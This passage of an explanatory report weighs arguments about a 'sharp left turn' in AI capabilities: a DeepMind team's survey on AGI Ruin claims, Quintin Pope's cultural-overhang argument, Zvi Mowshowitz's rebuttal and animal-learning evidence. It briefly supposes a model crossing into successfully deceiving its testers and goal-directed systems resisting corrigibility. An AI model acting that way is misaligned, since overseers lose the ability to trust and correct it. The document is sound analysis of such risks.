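| 1 and 2 | 22: intelligence has a simple core, alignment has none | Among the most disputed | 1 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
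| 1a | 15: fast gains in ability are likely and may break many safeguards at once | Among the most disputed | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
| 2 | 23: corrigibility goes against the natural reasoning of a goal-directed system | Among the most accepted | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree |
| 3 | 4: the world cannot just decide not to build AGI | Among the most disputed | 3 unclear, 1 mostly disagree |

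The team found the point behind Claim 3 least persuasive. One member thought cooperation between Western AI laboratories was feasible and might gain enough time, even if a worldwide agreement was very difficult. Both comments on point 22 were about alignment. One suggested that "help this agent" is a fairly simple core for it, and the other that some systems might be drawn toward alignment in the way Soares expects them to be drawn toward general ability.

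The team had a reservation even about point 23, which it largely accepted. Members thought developers could avoid building the kind of system it describes, one that cares only about the consequences of its actions. Part 1 cites no point from *AGI Ruin* for Claim 1b. One of the members who mostly agreed that gains would be fast added that fast gains are not necessarily discontinuous.

Yudkowsky writes that operating at a high level of intelligence is a drastic change from operating at a lower one. One DeepMind team member mostly disagreed, saying that the claim depends on a sharp left turn, which "doesn't seem that likely to me". Another team member asked why developers should hope that alignment carries over to dangerous situations when they could train for what they want in those situations.

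The survey covered a small sample from one laboratory. Respondents often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and the organizers later wished they had asked for separate ratings of agreement and risk.

### What the claims made testable

Claim 1 comes closest to describing a test. Researchers can give a system tasks from a domain that its training did not target and see how well it does without tuning. But they first have to agree on what counts as a new domain, which can be hard, as a dispute from April 2026 shows.

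In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, the forum user lc went through *AGI Ruin* point by point and concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong to say that abilities readily spread to unwanted tasks. lc argued that AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and that each skill improved much faster than the others when it was trained. A commenter replied that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that a company can push one skill only slightly ahead of the rest. lc suggested that people at the companies could settle the matter by revealing how much of the gain from software training carries over to other work.

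Claim 1b doesn't specify how large or fast a "discrete" transition must be. In April 2026, lc judged that the fast gains Yudkowsky described had not yet arrived and that systems were getting more powerful only gradually. Steady progress counts against Claim 1b, but not necessarily against Claim 2. As another commenter pointed out, danger may rise suddenly even when ability does not. A model could go from failing to deceive its testers to succeeding after an upgrade no bigger than the one before.

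Claim 2 doesn't specify which techniques have to fail. The methods that aligned an early language model may well be useless on one built several years later, and in that sense Claim 2 could come true without causing harm. lc argues that developers need their current methods to work only on the next model, and can then improve them before the one after that. Claim 2 is dangerous if the step from one model to the next is too large for this, and nobody in the DeepMind group estimated how large that step would have to be.

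The proposed mechanisms are easier to test than the claims. Researchers could freeze a model's parameters, let one copy keep notes on its work while another starts fresh each time, and compare how quickly the two improve. They could then give both copies the same safety tests to see whether the copy with notes still behaves as its developers trained it to.

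## Pope's 2023 reply: culture explains the human jump

The DeepMind researchers compared an AI that keeps notes on its work to human culture, which changes much faster than genes. Pope starts from the same fact in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published in April 2023, but draws the opposite conclusion. He accepts that human abilities jumped, but argues that they did so because culture let people pass on an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost, and that AI training wastes nothing on that scale. If he is right, AI developers have no reason to expect a similar jump from the same cause.

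### One generation of animals and one of humans

Pope describes a generation of an animal species in four steps:

1. A new generation is born.
2. The animals learn throughout their lives, and their brains together make many billions of small updates.
3. They die, and death erases everything they learned.
4. Some of them left more offspring than others, so the mix of genes in the species shifts slightly.

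Pope's description of animals, in which only genes carry anything to the next generation, fits octopuses well. They are good learners, but a mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young learn nothing from her. Some other animals do learn from their parents, and critics later cited this against Pope's argument.

For humans, Pope adds a step before death in which the older generation passes some of its knowledge to the younger one. He compares this to *distillation*, in which developers train one AI model on the outputs of another. The child gets better material to learn from, such as a demonstration of how to make a fishhook, and can start where its parents finished.

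### How much faster culture moves

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates per generation. He also assumes that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture. That leaves the equivalent of about 126,000 updates in the time natural selection takes one step. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

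This calculation treats each generation of natural selection as one step and assumes that the step carries as much useful information as one brain update. Pope thinks a brain update probably carries more, which would widen the gap. But natural selection acts on many genes at once, so one generation can shift the frequencies of many variants. Each shift is small, since even the strongly favored dark moths needed about 50 generations to take over. It isn't obvious how to compare these shifts with a change in one brain.

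The retained fraction is also a guess. The table shows how many times faster culture would move than genes under other assumptions. In the last column, one generation of natural selection carries as much information as 1,000 brain updates.

| Share of learning that enters culture | Equal information per step | Genetic step worth 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 | 126 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 | 1.3 |
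| 1 in 100 million | 13 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1.26 billion | 1 | 0.001 |

With equal steps, culture stays ahead even if people retain only one part in 100 million. If both assumptions are less favorable, the advantage can disappear. Pope also counts only a single brain, and his case would be stronger if he included the many people in a generation who discover different things. The claim that culture can improve faster than genes is therefore fairly safe, but the figure of 100,000 is unreliable. The size of the gap matters because Pope's main reason for not expecting a similar jump in AI is that no gap in AI development is nearly as large.

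Each generation must also add new knowledge to what it passes on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lifetime of learning adds 1,000 units of skill and that genes add 1 unit per generation. After 1,000 generations without culture, an animal has 2,000 units, half from its genes and half from its own experience. If each generation also adds 10 new units to a shared stock, the total is 12,000, but if parents only hand down the same 10 units they received, the total is 2,010.

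The same example shows how a smooth improvement in brains could lead to an abrupt rise in ability. If lifetime learning doubles, the animal without culture goes from 2,000 units to 3,000. With culture, each generation now adds 20 units to the stock, and the total goes from 12,000 to 23,000. Pope believes our ancestors' brains improved steadily, but that this made little difference until learning could accumulate.

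Soares attributes the jump to human brains reaching a general way of thinking. Pope argues that no individual brain had to become much better at anything, and he sees "no reason to suppose some general tendency towards extreme sharpness". But something must have enabled humans to pass on more knowledge than other animals do. If it was a slight improvement in the brain, then a small change in the learner had a huge effect, even though it came through culture.

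Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that the start of cultural transmission can't explain every jump in human history, because farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups that already had culture. The commenter suspected that this second jump had more to do with general facts about human intelligence, in which case AI might make a similar jump.

### Why AI training has no similar overhang

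The overhang in human evolution was all the learning that was lost when individuals died. An AI developer would need a very odd training scheme to create a similar one. An outer search would choose a training procedure, train a model from scratch for billions of steps, delete the model, and then adjust the procedure once. Progress would speed up enormously as soon as each model could pass its knowledge to the next.

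Developers instead put a large amount of computing power (*compute*) into a single training run, where every update builds on the ones before it. They plan the run using *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to earlier runs that predict how performance improves with compute, and they test settings on small models first. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A hundred test runs, each using a thousandth of the final run's compute, would together use a tenth as much as the final run. Pope therefore says that AI developers have, in a sense, already taken evolution's sharp left turn.

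Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4 had used as much compute as the final training run. Later figures suggest that the work around a final run can use much more compute than he supposed. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research, so it covers much more than tuning. But even if OpenAI could have recovered all the learning from that work, it would have gained a factor of about ten, far less than the factor of a billion in Pope's argument.

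Developers discard a lot when they train each new model from scratch, but Pope replies that each leading model uses far more compute than the one before. If every model uses g times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 1/(g − 1) times as much as the newest. Epoch AI puts the historical increase at around 100 times for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, so reusing all the earlier compute would add only about 1%. GPT-5 was an exception because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so reusing the earlier compute would have more than doubled its total. That would be a useful gain, but a tiny one beside what Pope attributes to culture.

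This seems a good answer for training runs, but it is weaker for what a model works out after training. If its parameters are frozen, the model loses those discoveries when a task ends, unless someone saves them. That loss resembles an animal's death more than discarding a test run does, and it grows as models spend longer working as agents. Comparing the compute of training runs can't show how much a model would gain by keeping what it learns from its tasks.

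### Evidence from two-level training

AI researchers have experimented with training that has an inner and an outer loop. Pope takes the results as evidence that giving the inner loop vastly more resources is inefficient. His main example comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Their method, MAML, trains a network so that it can learn a new task from very few examples:

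1. The network starts with parameters θ. The researchers draw several tasks, such as telling five kinds of object apart after seeing one labeled picture of each.
2. In the inner loop, a copy of the network adapts to each task with one or a few steps of gradient descent on that task's examples.
3. Each adapted copy then classifies new examples from its task.
4. The outer loop changes θ to reduce the errors of the adapted copies. The copies are not needed again, and the next round begins from the new θ.

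An adapted copy is a little like an animal that learns during its life and then dies, while the starting parameters, θ, persist like the genome. But the outer loop uses much better information than natural selection does. It calculates how each starting parameter affected the copies' errors, whereas natural selection depends only on how well an animal reproduced.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs, using 64 classes for training and 24 others for testing. Each test image could belong to one of five classes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. MAML was right 48.7% of the time with one labeled example per class and 63.1% with five. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the examples was right 28.9% and 49.8% of the time.

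Pope says that MAML used between 10 and 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer loop. He doesn't explain the figure, but it matches the number of inner updates per outer update in most of the experiments. With five examples per class on MiniImageNet, MAML took five inner steps on each of two tasks, which makes 10. Some of the experiments with simulated robots used one step on each of 40 tasks. One experiment on handwritten characters used five steps on each of 16 tasks, or 80. Counting updates gives only a rough estimate of compute, because an outer update that traces errors back through the inner steps takes more compute than an inner update.

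In the second study Pope cites, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues examined what the inner loop contributes. They distinguished the network's last layer, the head, from the rest, the body. The head has to adapt because the labels change from task to task. The body might learn something new about each task, or it might just reuse features the outer loop already found.

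The researchers first trained a network with MAML and then stopped the body from adapting to the test tasks. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They went on to remove more of the inner loop, with these results on MiniImageNet:

| What adapts in the inner loop | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
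| Whole network, in training and testing | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head only, in training and testing | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Head only in training, nothing in testing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Nothing in training or testing | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| Untrained network with random parameters | 32.9% | 43.2% |

Pope writes that performance stayed about the same even without any inner loop. That is true only if the inner loop is removed after training. When Raghu and colleagues trained a network without one, its accuracy with five examples was no better than a random network's.

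They also found that the simpler method, which adapts only the head, made each training step about 1.7 times as fast. If the inner loop had used ten times as much compute as the outer one, removing almost all of it would have made training close to eleven times as fast. So Pope overstates either how much compute the inner loop used or how much of that compute the researchers removed.

A later result, reported in *Meta-ticket* (2022), narrows the finding further. BOIL, a variant that adapts the body instead of the head in the inner loop, does better than both earlier methods when the test tasks come from a different dataset. Reusing old features may be enough for familiar kinds of task, but the unfamiliar tasks that the jump claim is about seem to need new learning.

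The two studies support Pope's modest point that researchers have not found it useful to copy evolution's ratio of inner-loop to outer-loop steps. They are weak evidence about what a long inner loop could do, because MAML's inner loops took one to five steps in training, while a human brain makes about a billion updates.

### Three conditions for repeating the human jump

Pope argues that a developer could get a sharp left turn in the way evolution did only by meeting three conditions:

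1. **Build an inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human values.** The brain learns from rewards and from errors in its predictions, and neither refers to genetic fitness.
2. **Give the inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.** Pope suggests that developers who fear they have done this by accident look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than their own optimizer does.
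3. **Let the inner optimizer run without supervision.** Natural selection doesn't step in when a person starts to learn habits that reduce fitness.

Pope compares evolution to EVO-Inc., an imaginary car maker run by insane space clowns, whose cars sometimes explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from these explosions because they would never do that. He concludes that forecasters should stop citing human evolution altogether once they know what caused the human jump and that AI development lacks that cause.

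Meeting the three conditions would not be enough to produce a jump. By Pope's account, animals with brains had met them for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared, but lacked a way to preserve what each brain learned. A developer who met the conditions and also added a way to preserve learning would be copying the human case much more closely.

Pope's conditions also aren't necessary for every kind of sharp left turn. If useful reasoning is an attractor, as Soares thinks, ordinary gradient descent could reach it in a single training run that meets none of them. Pope's argument weakens the historical evidence for Soares's view but doesn't show that it is wrong.

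Training methods have also changed since Pope wrote. Developers now reward models for solving hard problems after long written reasoning, and one reader wondered whether this comes close to meeting all three conditions. Another pointed out that developers can train on the reasoning itself as well as the final answer, while natural selection cannot use what an animal perceived during its life. That reader added that a model, unlike a newborn brain, starts each problem with what it has already learned about human values.

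### How a fast takeoff could still happen

Pope doesn't rule out a *fast takeoff*, a rapid rise in AI abilities from any cause. He describes two ways that it could happen.

In the first, AIs do AI research, and each improvement makes them better at producing the next. Pope expects progress to speed up sharply around the point where AIs contribute more than people do. This process has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding that its model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on a task, and *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in 2026 that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. If human and AI contributions simply add together, AIs would match people's contribution at a factor of 2.

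In the second, AIs seek out training data that gives them new abilities. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might run a very fast cycle of collecting and analyzing biological data. Pope considers this riskier because current models get their values and goals mainly from their data. Changing the optimizer or the network's design probably wouldn't make a language model much less kind, but many rounds of training on its own outputs could gradually move it away from human values. He still expects the risk to be manageable, because training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. He also thinks an AI can refine its existing data only so far before it needs new experiments.

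Pope gives four reasons to expect either kind of takeoff to be milder than the human case:

1. **It would be less abrupt.** Neither process would suddenly release a form of learning many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.
2. **It would be easier to manage.** Developers can already study both processes in current systems and test how risky they are.
3. **The gains would be less general.** Pope thinks humans became capable in so many fields because science and other parts of culture kept widening what each generation could learn from. He therefore sees no reason to expect sudden breadth in an AI without a matching expansion of its training data.
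4. **Alignment would probably carry over.** Pope expects existing alignment techniques to keep working, with some adjustment, after the kinds of technical advance that AI researchers have made so far.

The first reason is less reassuring than it sounds, because the human jump is an extreme comparison. If culture sped up progress 100,000 times, an AI takeoff could be a thousand times milder and still speed progress up a hundredfold, so that ten years of progress would take about five weeks.

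The second reason depends on problems showing up early, but Soares expects the most important ones to appear only after the jump. Experiments can still test specific proposed mechanisms, such as a model drifting as it trains on its own outputs.

The third reason is open to a different objection. Language models already train on much of the scientific literature. One reader suggested that an AI might reach a level of understanding at which this material suddenly became much more useful. Its abilities could then grow in many fields at once without any new data. The overhang would be knowledge that the AI had seen but could not yet use well, rather than learning that a previous generation had lost.

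The fourth reason is that Pope's arithmetic about culture doesn't address the alignment-failure claim. He argues separately that people's neglect of genetic fitness is no warning about AI, because each human lifetime is, in his view, a new training run. Finding out whether alignment techniques keep working requires experiments on AI models, and Pope himself calls for careful measurements.

In September 2023, the essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest asked for new considerations about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, and received 135 entries. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and Schukraft writes that they sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly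 for a conclusion they rejected. The prize brought the essay more attention and prompted longer rebuttals, which disputed its account of animal learning and its rule for discarding the comparison with evolution.

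## Whether an explained event can still count as evidence

From his account of culture, Pope drew a rule about what forecasters may treat as evidence. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* states it in three steps:

- If we understand the mechanism behind the human jump,
- and that mechanism does not apply to AI development,
- then there is no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

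Pope rules out citing evolution even as an "illustrative example".

Suppose a builder puts a new kind of wiring into every house on a street, and one house burns down. The neighbors now have a reason to worry about their own wiring. If investigators find that lightning struck the house, and that it was the only one without a lightning rod, the neighbors can go back to worrying as much as they did before the fire. But if the investigators find that a wire overheated, the neighbors should worry more, even though the fire has been explained just as well. An explained event can therefore still be evidence, depending on whether the same cause could operate elsewhere, which is why Pope's rule needs its second step.

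In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (October 2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to Pope's rule. He thought it would rule out most arguments based on a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases that forecasters often rely on, and he had never seen Pope or other skeptics apply it elsewhere.

A commenter defended the rule with an example from biology. Biologists can explain why natural selection does not normally favor groups over individuals. The commenter argued that we shouldn't conclude from this that elections don't favor groups either, because voting systems have political parties built into them.

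### A world without the jump

Mowshowitz's main argument relies on a hypothetical history in which civilization took millions of years to reach its present level through steady gains, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He says it would be crazy for this history not to change anyone's expectations about AI, and concludes that what actually happened must be evidence too.

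This step is valid. Before people see the evidence, their credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences they might have afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding no jump would lower their credence, finding a jump has to raise it. A commenter defending Pope overlooked this, agreeing that a world without a jump would greatly strengthen the case for optimism but denying that the actual jump supports pessimism at all. The jump must support pessimism at least slightly, though Mowshowitz's argument doesn't show how much.

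Pope answered Mowshowitz in a comment describing two kinds of argument he considers mistaken. The first uses the human jump as evidence for an AI jump. As Pope reads him, Soares thinks the human jump was almost certain if search processes generally tend to produce jumps and almost impossible if they don't, which would make it very strong evidence for that tendency. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because evolution had been wasting so much learning, so it is no evidence for a general tendency.

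He called Mowshowitz's alternative history almost impossible. It would contradict nearly all his models of how search processes gain abilities, and his expectations about AI would then depend on whatever models replaced them.

### How much a known cause matters

Numbers invented for this report can illustrate how far apart Pope's and Mowshowitz's positions are. Let H be the claim that search processes tend to produce jumps, meaning sudden gains by an inner optimizer. Suppose H starts with a probability of 0.3, and a jump in the human case has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. Observing the human jump then raises the probability of H to 0.3 × 0.9 divided by (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.56.

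Now suppose that culture was a sufficient cause, giving the jump a probability of 0.95 whether or not H is true. The jump is then not evidence for or against H, and the probability of H stays at 0.3.

Someone might think there is only a 50% chance that culture was such a cause, whether or not H is true. For them, the jump has a probability of 0.925 if H is true (halfway between 0.95 and 0.9) and 0.625 if H is false (halfway between 0.95 and 0.3), so the jump raises their probability of H to about 0.39. The table also shows the result for someone who is 90% sure that culture was such a cause, and what each person would have concluded from a history without a jump.

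| Chance that culture was a sufficient cause | H after a jump | H if there had been no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the 90% row, Mowshowitz is right that a history without a jump would have been reassuring, since the probability of H would have fallen to 0.17. Pope is also nearly right that the actual jump means nothing. Someone who is 90% sure about culture already expects a jump, so seeing one raises the probability of H by only 0.01.

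The first column lists credences before considering the jump. The jump is evidence for both the cultural explanation and H, and it raises a 50% credence in that explanation to 66%. Someone who is still 50% sure of the explanation after considering the jump should put H at about 0.43.

The table also leaves out the possibility that the power of culture is itself evidence about H. Perhaps culture took off because search processes tend to build fast learners that are held back by one small obstacle. Suppose culture had a 70% chance of being a sufficient cause of the jump if H is true, and a 40% chance if H is false. Then even someone who is certain that culture caused the jump should raise their probability for H to about 0.43.

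### Changing what evolution stands for

In the second pattern Pope describes, people try to rescue the analogy by giving evolution a different role, which he says they often do when he explains his objection in person. For example, they may compare evolution to the programmers instead of to SGD. Pope thinks this fails for the same reason, since what leads programmers to choose a training method is very different from what led evolution to produce brains.

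He accepts that in both evolution and AI development, a more powerful search running for more steps makes more progress. For AI, this implies only that the present trend will continue as developers add compute, but it implies explosive progress for human evolution because culture suddenly put about a billion times more learning to use. His essay's figure of 100,000 is lower because it allows for learning that people fail to pass on.

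When Pope works through the comparison in this way, he gets only lessons that he considers obvious:

- More optimization leads to faster progress.
- Human-level general intelligence is possible.
- Developers shouldn't spend most of their compute searching for better network designs.
- A new copy of a system, trained on different data, will behave differently.

Mowshowitz complained that Pope often cites similarities between humans and AIs when they suggest a good outcome. Pope replied that the brain is a better guide than evolution because brain learning and AI training share components that play similar roles. For example, brains learn without gradient descent, so other learning rules must be able to compete with it, at least in brain-like networks. Brains also need much less data than GPT-4 did, so more efficient designs must exist. This position is consistent, but it means Pope must also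 accept any bad news from the brain, such as how readily children learn to deceive the adults raising them.

A commenter on Pope's essay defended the argument from evolution in another way, by applying it to the whole world instead of a single developer. The commenter argued that some groups would ignore safety, and that one group's training run might produce important new abilities. Pope answered that no developer would suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more compute than any before it. The commenter called this a straw man, because a better algorithm could also produce new abilities. Pope agreed that jumps from such sources were more likely, and said his essay was mainly about whether evolution is evidence for a jump. So even if his rule is correct, it removes only one reason to expect a jump.

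In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes accepts that human evolution is not a great analogy for AGI and instead tells a story about a designer who sets up humanity and then goes away for 100,000 years. Because the designer is fictional, the story can't raise or lower the probability of H. It can show which features of a situation would be dangerous, but someone still has to check whether AI development has them.

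### How close the parallel has to be

Much of the exchange concerned the three conditions that Pope said a developer would have to meet to repeat the human jump. Mowshowitz thought these conditions were stricter than necessary. He argued that an inner optimizer is equally dangerous whether developers build it deliberately or by accident. It also doesn't need billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer, as long as it is better at the things that matter. And the outer optimizer may supervise it but still be too weak to control it. Mowshowitz pointed out that natural selection does supervise culture to some extent. Monastic movements, for example, had few children and stayed small.

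Pope replied that his conditions applied only to a sharp left turn with the same cause as the human one, not to misalignment in general. His essay does say this, and Mowshowitz admitted he hadn't fully had the distinction in mind. But Mowshowitz still couldn't see why the parallel should depend on details such as a factor of a billion.

Pope and Mowshowitz disagreed more deeply about AIs that do AI research. Mowshowitz thinks this is very similar to people working out how to teach other people, and that an AI collecting its own training data is like adults preparing lessons for their children. Pope attributes the human jump to teaching of this kind. Mowshowitz also argued that the stages of history have been getting shorter, with cultural transmission going back tens of thousands of years, farming civilization thousands, industrial civilization hundreds, and the information age decades. If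 AIs took over research, the next stage might last only a few years, which he called "a sharp enough left turn".

Pope considered the similarity low for AI research and moderate for data collection, but he objected to estimating risk from similarity. He would instead build separate causal models of human evolution and AI development, use human history to correct the estimates in the evolution model, and apply to the AI model only the corrections to causes that both models share. Mowshowitz agreed with this method and said they mostly disagreed about what the models should contain.

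Pope also pointed out that a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail as well as a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz answered that he expects any sufficiently large advance to break alignment under all known techniques. His timeline doesn't support this, since it shows only that stages of history have been getting shorter.

Pope offered some evidence against the alignment-failure claim. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI, and said he expected no catastrophic conflict between any two. Mowshowitz took this as a general argument that alignment is easy. Pope replied that he meant something narrower: if AIs do the same kind of research as people, only faster, the research itself should not break alignment. Mowshowitz then asked why Pope had made the comparison if it wasn't meant to predict how future techniques would hold up. Pope did mean it as a forecast, but one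 that depends on AIs making the same kinds of advance as human researchers. One reader of his essay doubted this, and expected larger changes to the design of AI systems to interfere with alignment more.

### What is left to settle

Mowshowitz came to accept the logic of the rule. He wrote that if evolution was bound to produce a jump, there is no reason to cite the jump, and people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. He thinks people cite evolution because most of them wouldn't find those mechanisms obvious without seeing the result.

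The rule is sound as a rule about evidence if its premises hold and the power of culture is not itself a sign that H is true. Pope's wording also excludes illustrations, but the rule gives no reason to ban them, since an illustration can help explain an idea without being evidence for it. In another comment, Pope said more carefully that there is no valid inference from X happening in biological evolution to X eventually happening in machine learning, "at least for most alignment-relevant Xs" that people at MIRI often mention.

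The remaining disagreement is about facts, starting with how sure anyone can be that culture was enough to cause the human jump. Pope treats this as settled, while the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone knows what caused it. In the invented example, if confidence that culture was enough falls from 90% to 50%, the jump raises H by 0.09 instead of 0.014, or about six times as much.

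It is also uncertain whether AI development lacks the cause. It does if the cause was the loss of nearly all learning at death. But the cause may have been something broader, such as a fast learner becoming able to keep and build on what it learns, and an AI that saves its discoveries or helps to train its successor might fit that description. Human history would then be evidence about AI even if H is false. For example, someone who sees a 20% chance that AI development contains a cause as powerful as culture should put the probability of a jump by that route at about 19% (0.2 × 0.95).

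## Archaeological and animal evidence on culture as the cause

To explain the human jump, Pope claims that what other animals learned was lost when they died, and that human abilities took off because our ancestors began to pass some of their learning on. Biologists and archaeologists have evidence on both claims.

### Kulveit's objections

In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit calls Pope's account something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes. Offspring can watch their parents, inherit useful microbes from them, respond to hormones before birth, and grow up in surroundings that earlier generations altered, such as the pond behind a beaver dam. Since so many ways around the genetic bottleneck have evolved, Kulveit thinks it would be surprising if no species before humans had used one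 to make a huge gain of this kind.

Kulveit suggests that animals already learned about as much from each other as was worthwhile. Some other change then made learning from others more valuable, and our ancestors evolved to do more of it. That change may have been the start of cultural evolution. Once people copied a practice faster than its carriers died or forgot it, it could spread like an infection, and better versions could replace worse ones. This search for better practices ran in many brains at once and continued when any one person died. He thinks it led to fire, language and trade.

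Human children absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, which might seem to support Pope. Kulveit replies that this ability could be a result of culture, because for roughly 10,000 generations natural selection has favored people who do well in a cultural world. Similarly, chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but that doesn't show that dogs came about because their wild ancestors had unused docility.

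Kulveit also imagines a fantasy world in which repeating one string of 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed letters, casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Our ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to pass the string on before anyone discovered it, and its discovery would then have caused a sudden change. By the formula for the spread of dark moths, an inherited trait with a 50% advantage spreads from 1% to 99% of a population in about 23 generations, or less than 500 years for humans.

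Kulveit doesn't claim that culture began this way, and like Pope, he is suspicious of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution. He argues that nobody knows enough about what happened to rule out a comparison that suggests sudden change.

### What other animals learn from one another

Wild Sumatran orangutans eat about 250 different foods, and the young have to know most of them by eight or nine, when they start to live mainly alone. In *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025) used 22,547 hours of observations to simulate how the young learn these foods. A simulated youngster visited about 27 feeding patches a day. Its chance of exploring an unknown food depended on its age and on whether it was near another orangutan or had just watched one closely. Diets reliably reached adult breadth only when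 the young could learn from others in several ways.

This is good evidence against Pope's statement that death wipes out each generation's learning, since much of what an orangutan knows about food survives in its offspring. But passing on a list of foods can lead to the kind of growth Pope describes only if each generation also adds to the list.

Two experiments from 2024 show that animals can also learn skills from others that they apparently can't invent. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 animals in all, a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back.

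No chimpanzee managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 more chimpanzees learned the skill, all after seeing it work at least nine times. Another saw 406 successful attempts and never managed it.

The other experiment, reported in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), used a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar solution. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward by itself. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and never opened one. Five of the 15 bees that foraged beside a trained demonstrator, for at most 13.3 hours, learned to open the box.

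The five bees that succeeded had all watched a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. Five other bees were paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes, and none of them succeeded. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the successful bees learned by following close behind and making the same movement, which doesn't require sophisticated imitation.

In both experiments, people taught the skill to the first animal, so neither shows a species inventing something and then improving it. Wild bumblebees of this species may never get the chance to do this, because their colonies usually last one season and the queens that found the next ones have little opportunity to learn from experienced workers. This is very close to Pope's description of animal life, even though the bees can learn from one another.

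Kulveit also relies on *mirror neurons*, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond this way to hand actions, and he infers that monkeys can take in a lot of information by copying their parents. This is the weakest part of his case, because neuroscientists still disagree about what mirror neurons do, and a neuron's response to an action doesn't measure how much new skill the animal can learn by watching. Macaques, the monkeys in which researchers discovered these neurons, are poor at imitating unfamiliar actions. But Kulveit's broader point doesn't depend on mirror neurons, because the orangutan and chimpanzee studies measure behavior directly.

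Some evidence also suggests that animal traditions improve. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people reintroduced to places where earlier populations had died out. At first the sheep didn't migrate, but over decades their migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching good grazing higher up.

Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (*Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, 2024) found a few cases in which chimpanzees' complex sets of tools seem to have developed from simpler ones. According to the University of Zurich, genetic markers show that females had migrated between the places with the simple and complex versions. Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that our ancestors' groups had much more contact with one another, which let them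 combine more inventions.

According to *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science*, a review from February 2026, a central debate is still whether any of this counts as *cumulative culture*, in which knowledge and skills build up over generations. The animal examples are modest either way. For example, chimpanzees were cracking nuts with stone hammers more than 4,000 years ago and still use stone hammers today.

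### Why human culture keeps growing

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents affect their offspring, including *epigenetic inheritance*, in which parents pass on changes in how genes are used. They concluded that neither accurate copying nor accumulation is unique to humans. For example, a young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and the fungus they farm is now genetically different from the wild kind.

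Morgan and Feldman think human culture is distinctive because it is *open-ended*. Other systems accumulate changes for a while and then reach a limit, but human culture has kept accumulating them. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that the limit comes from how animals think. Making breakfast involves getting out the pots, measuring the ingredients, cooking and serving, and each of these is a goal with its own steps. An animal that can't plan such nested sequences will soon run out of improvements to make and pass on.

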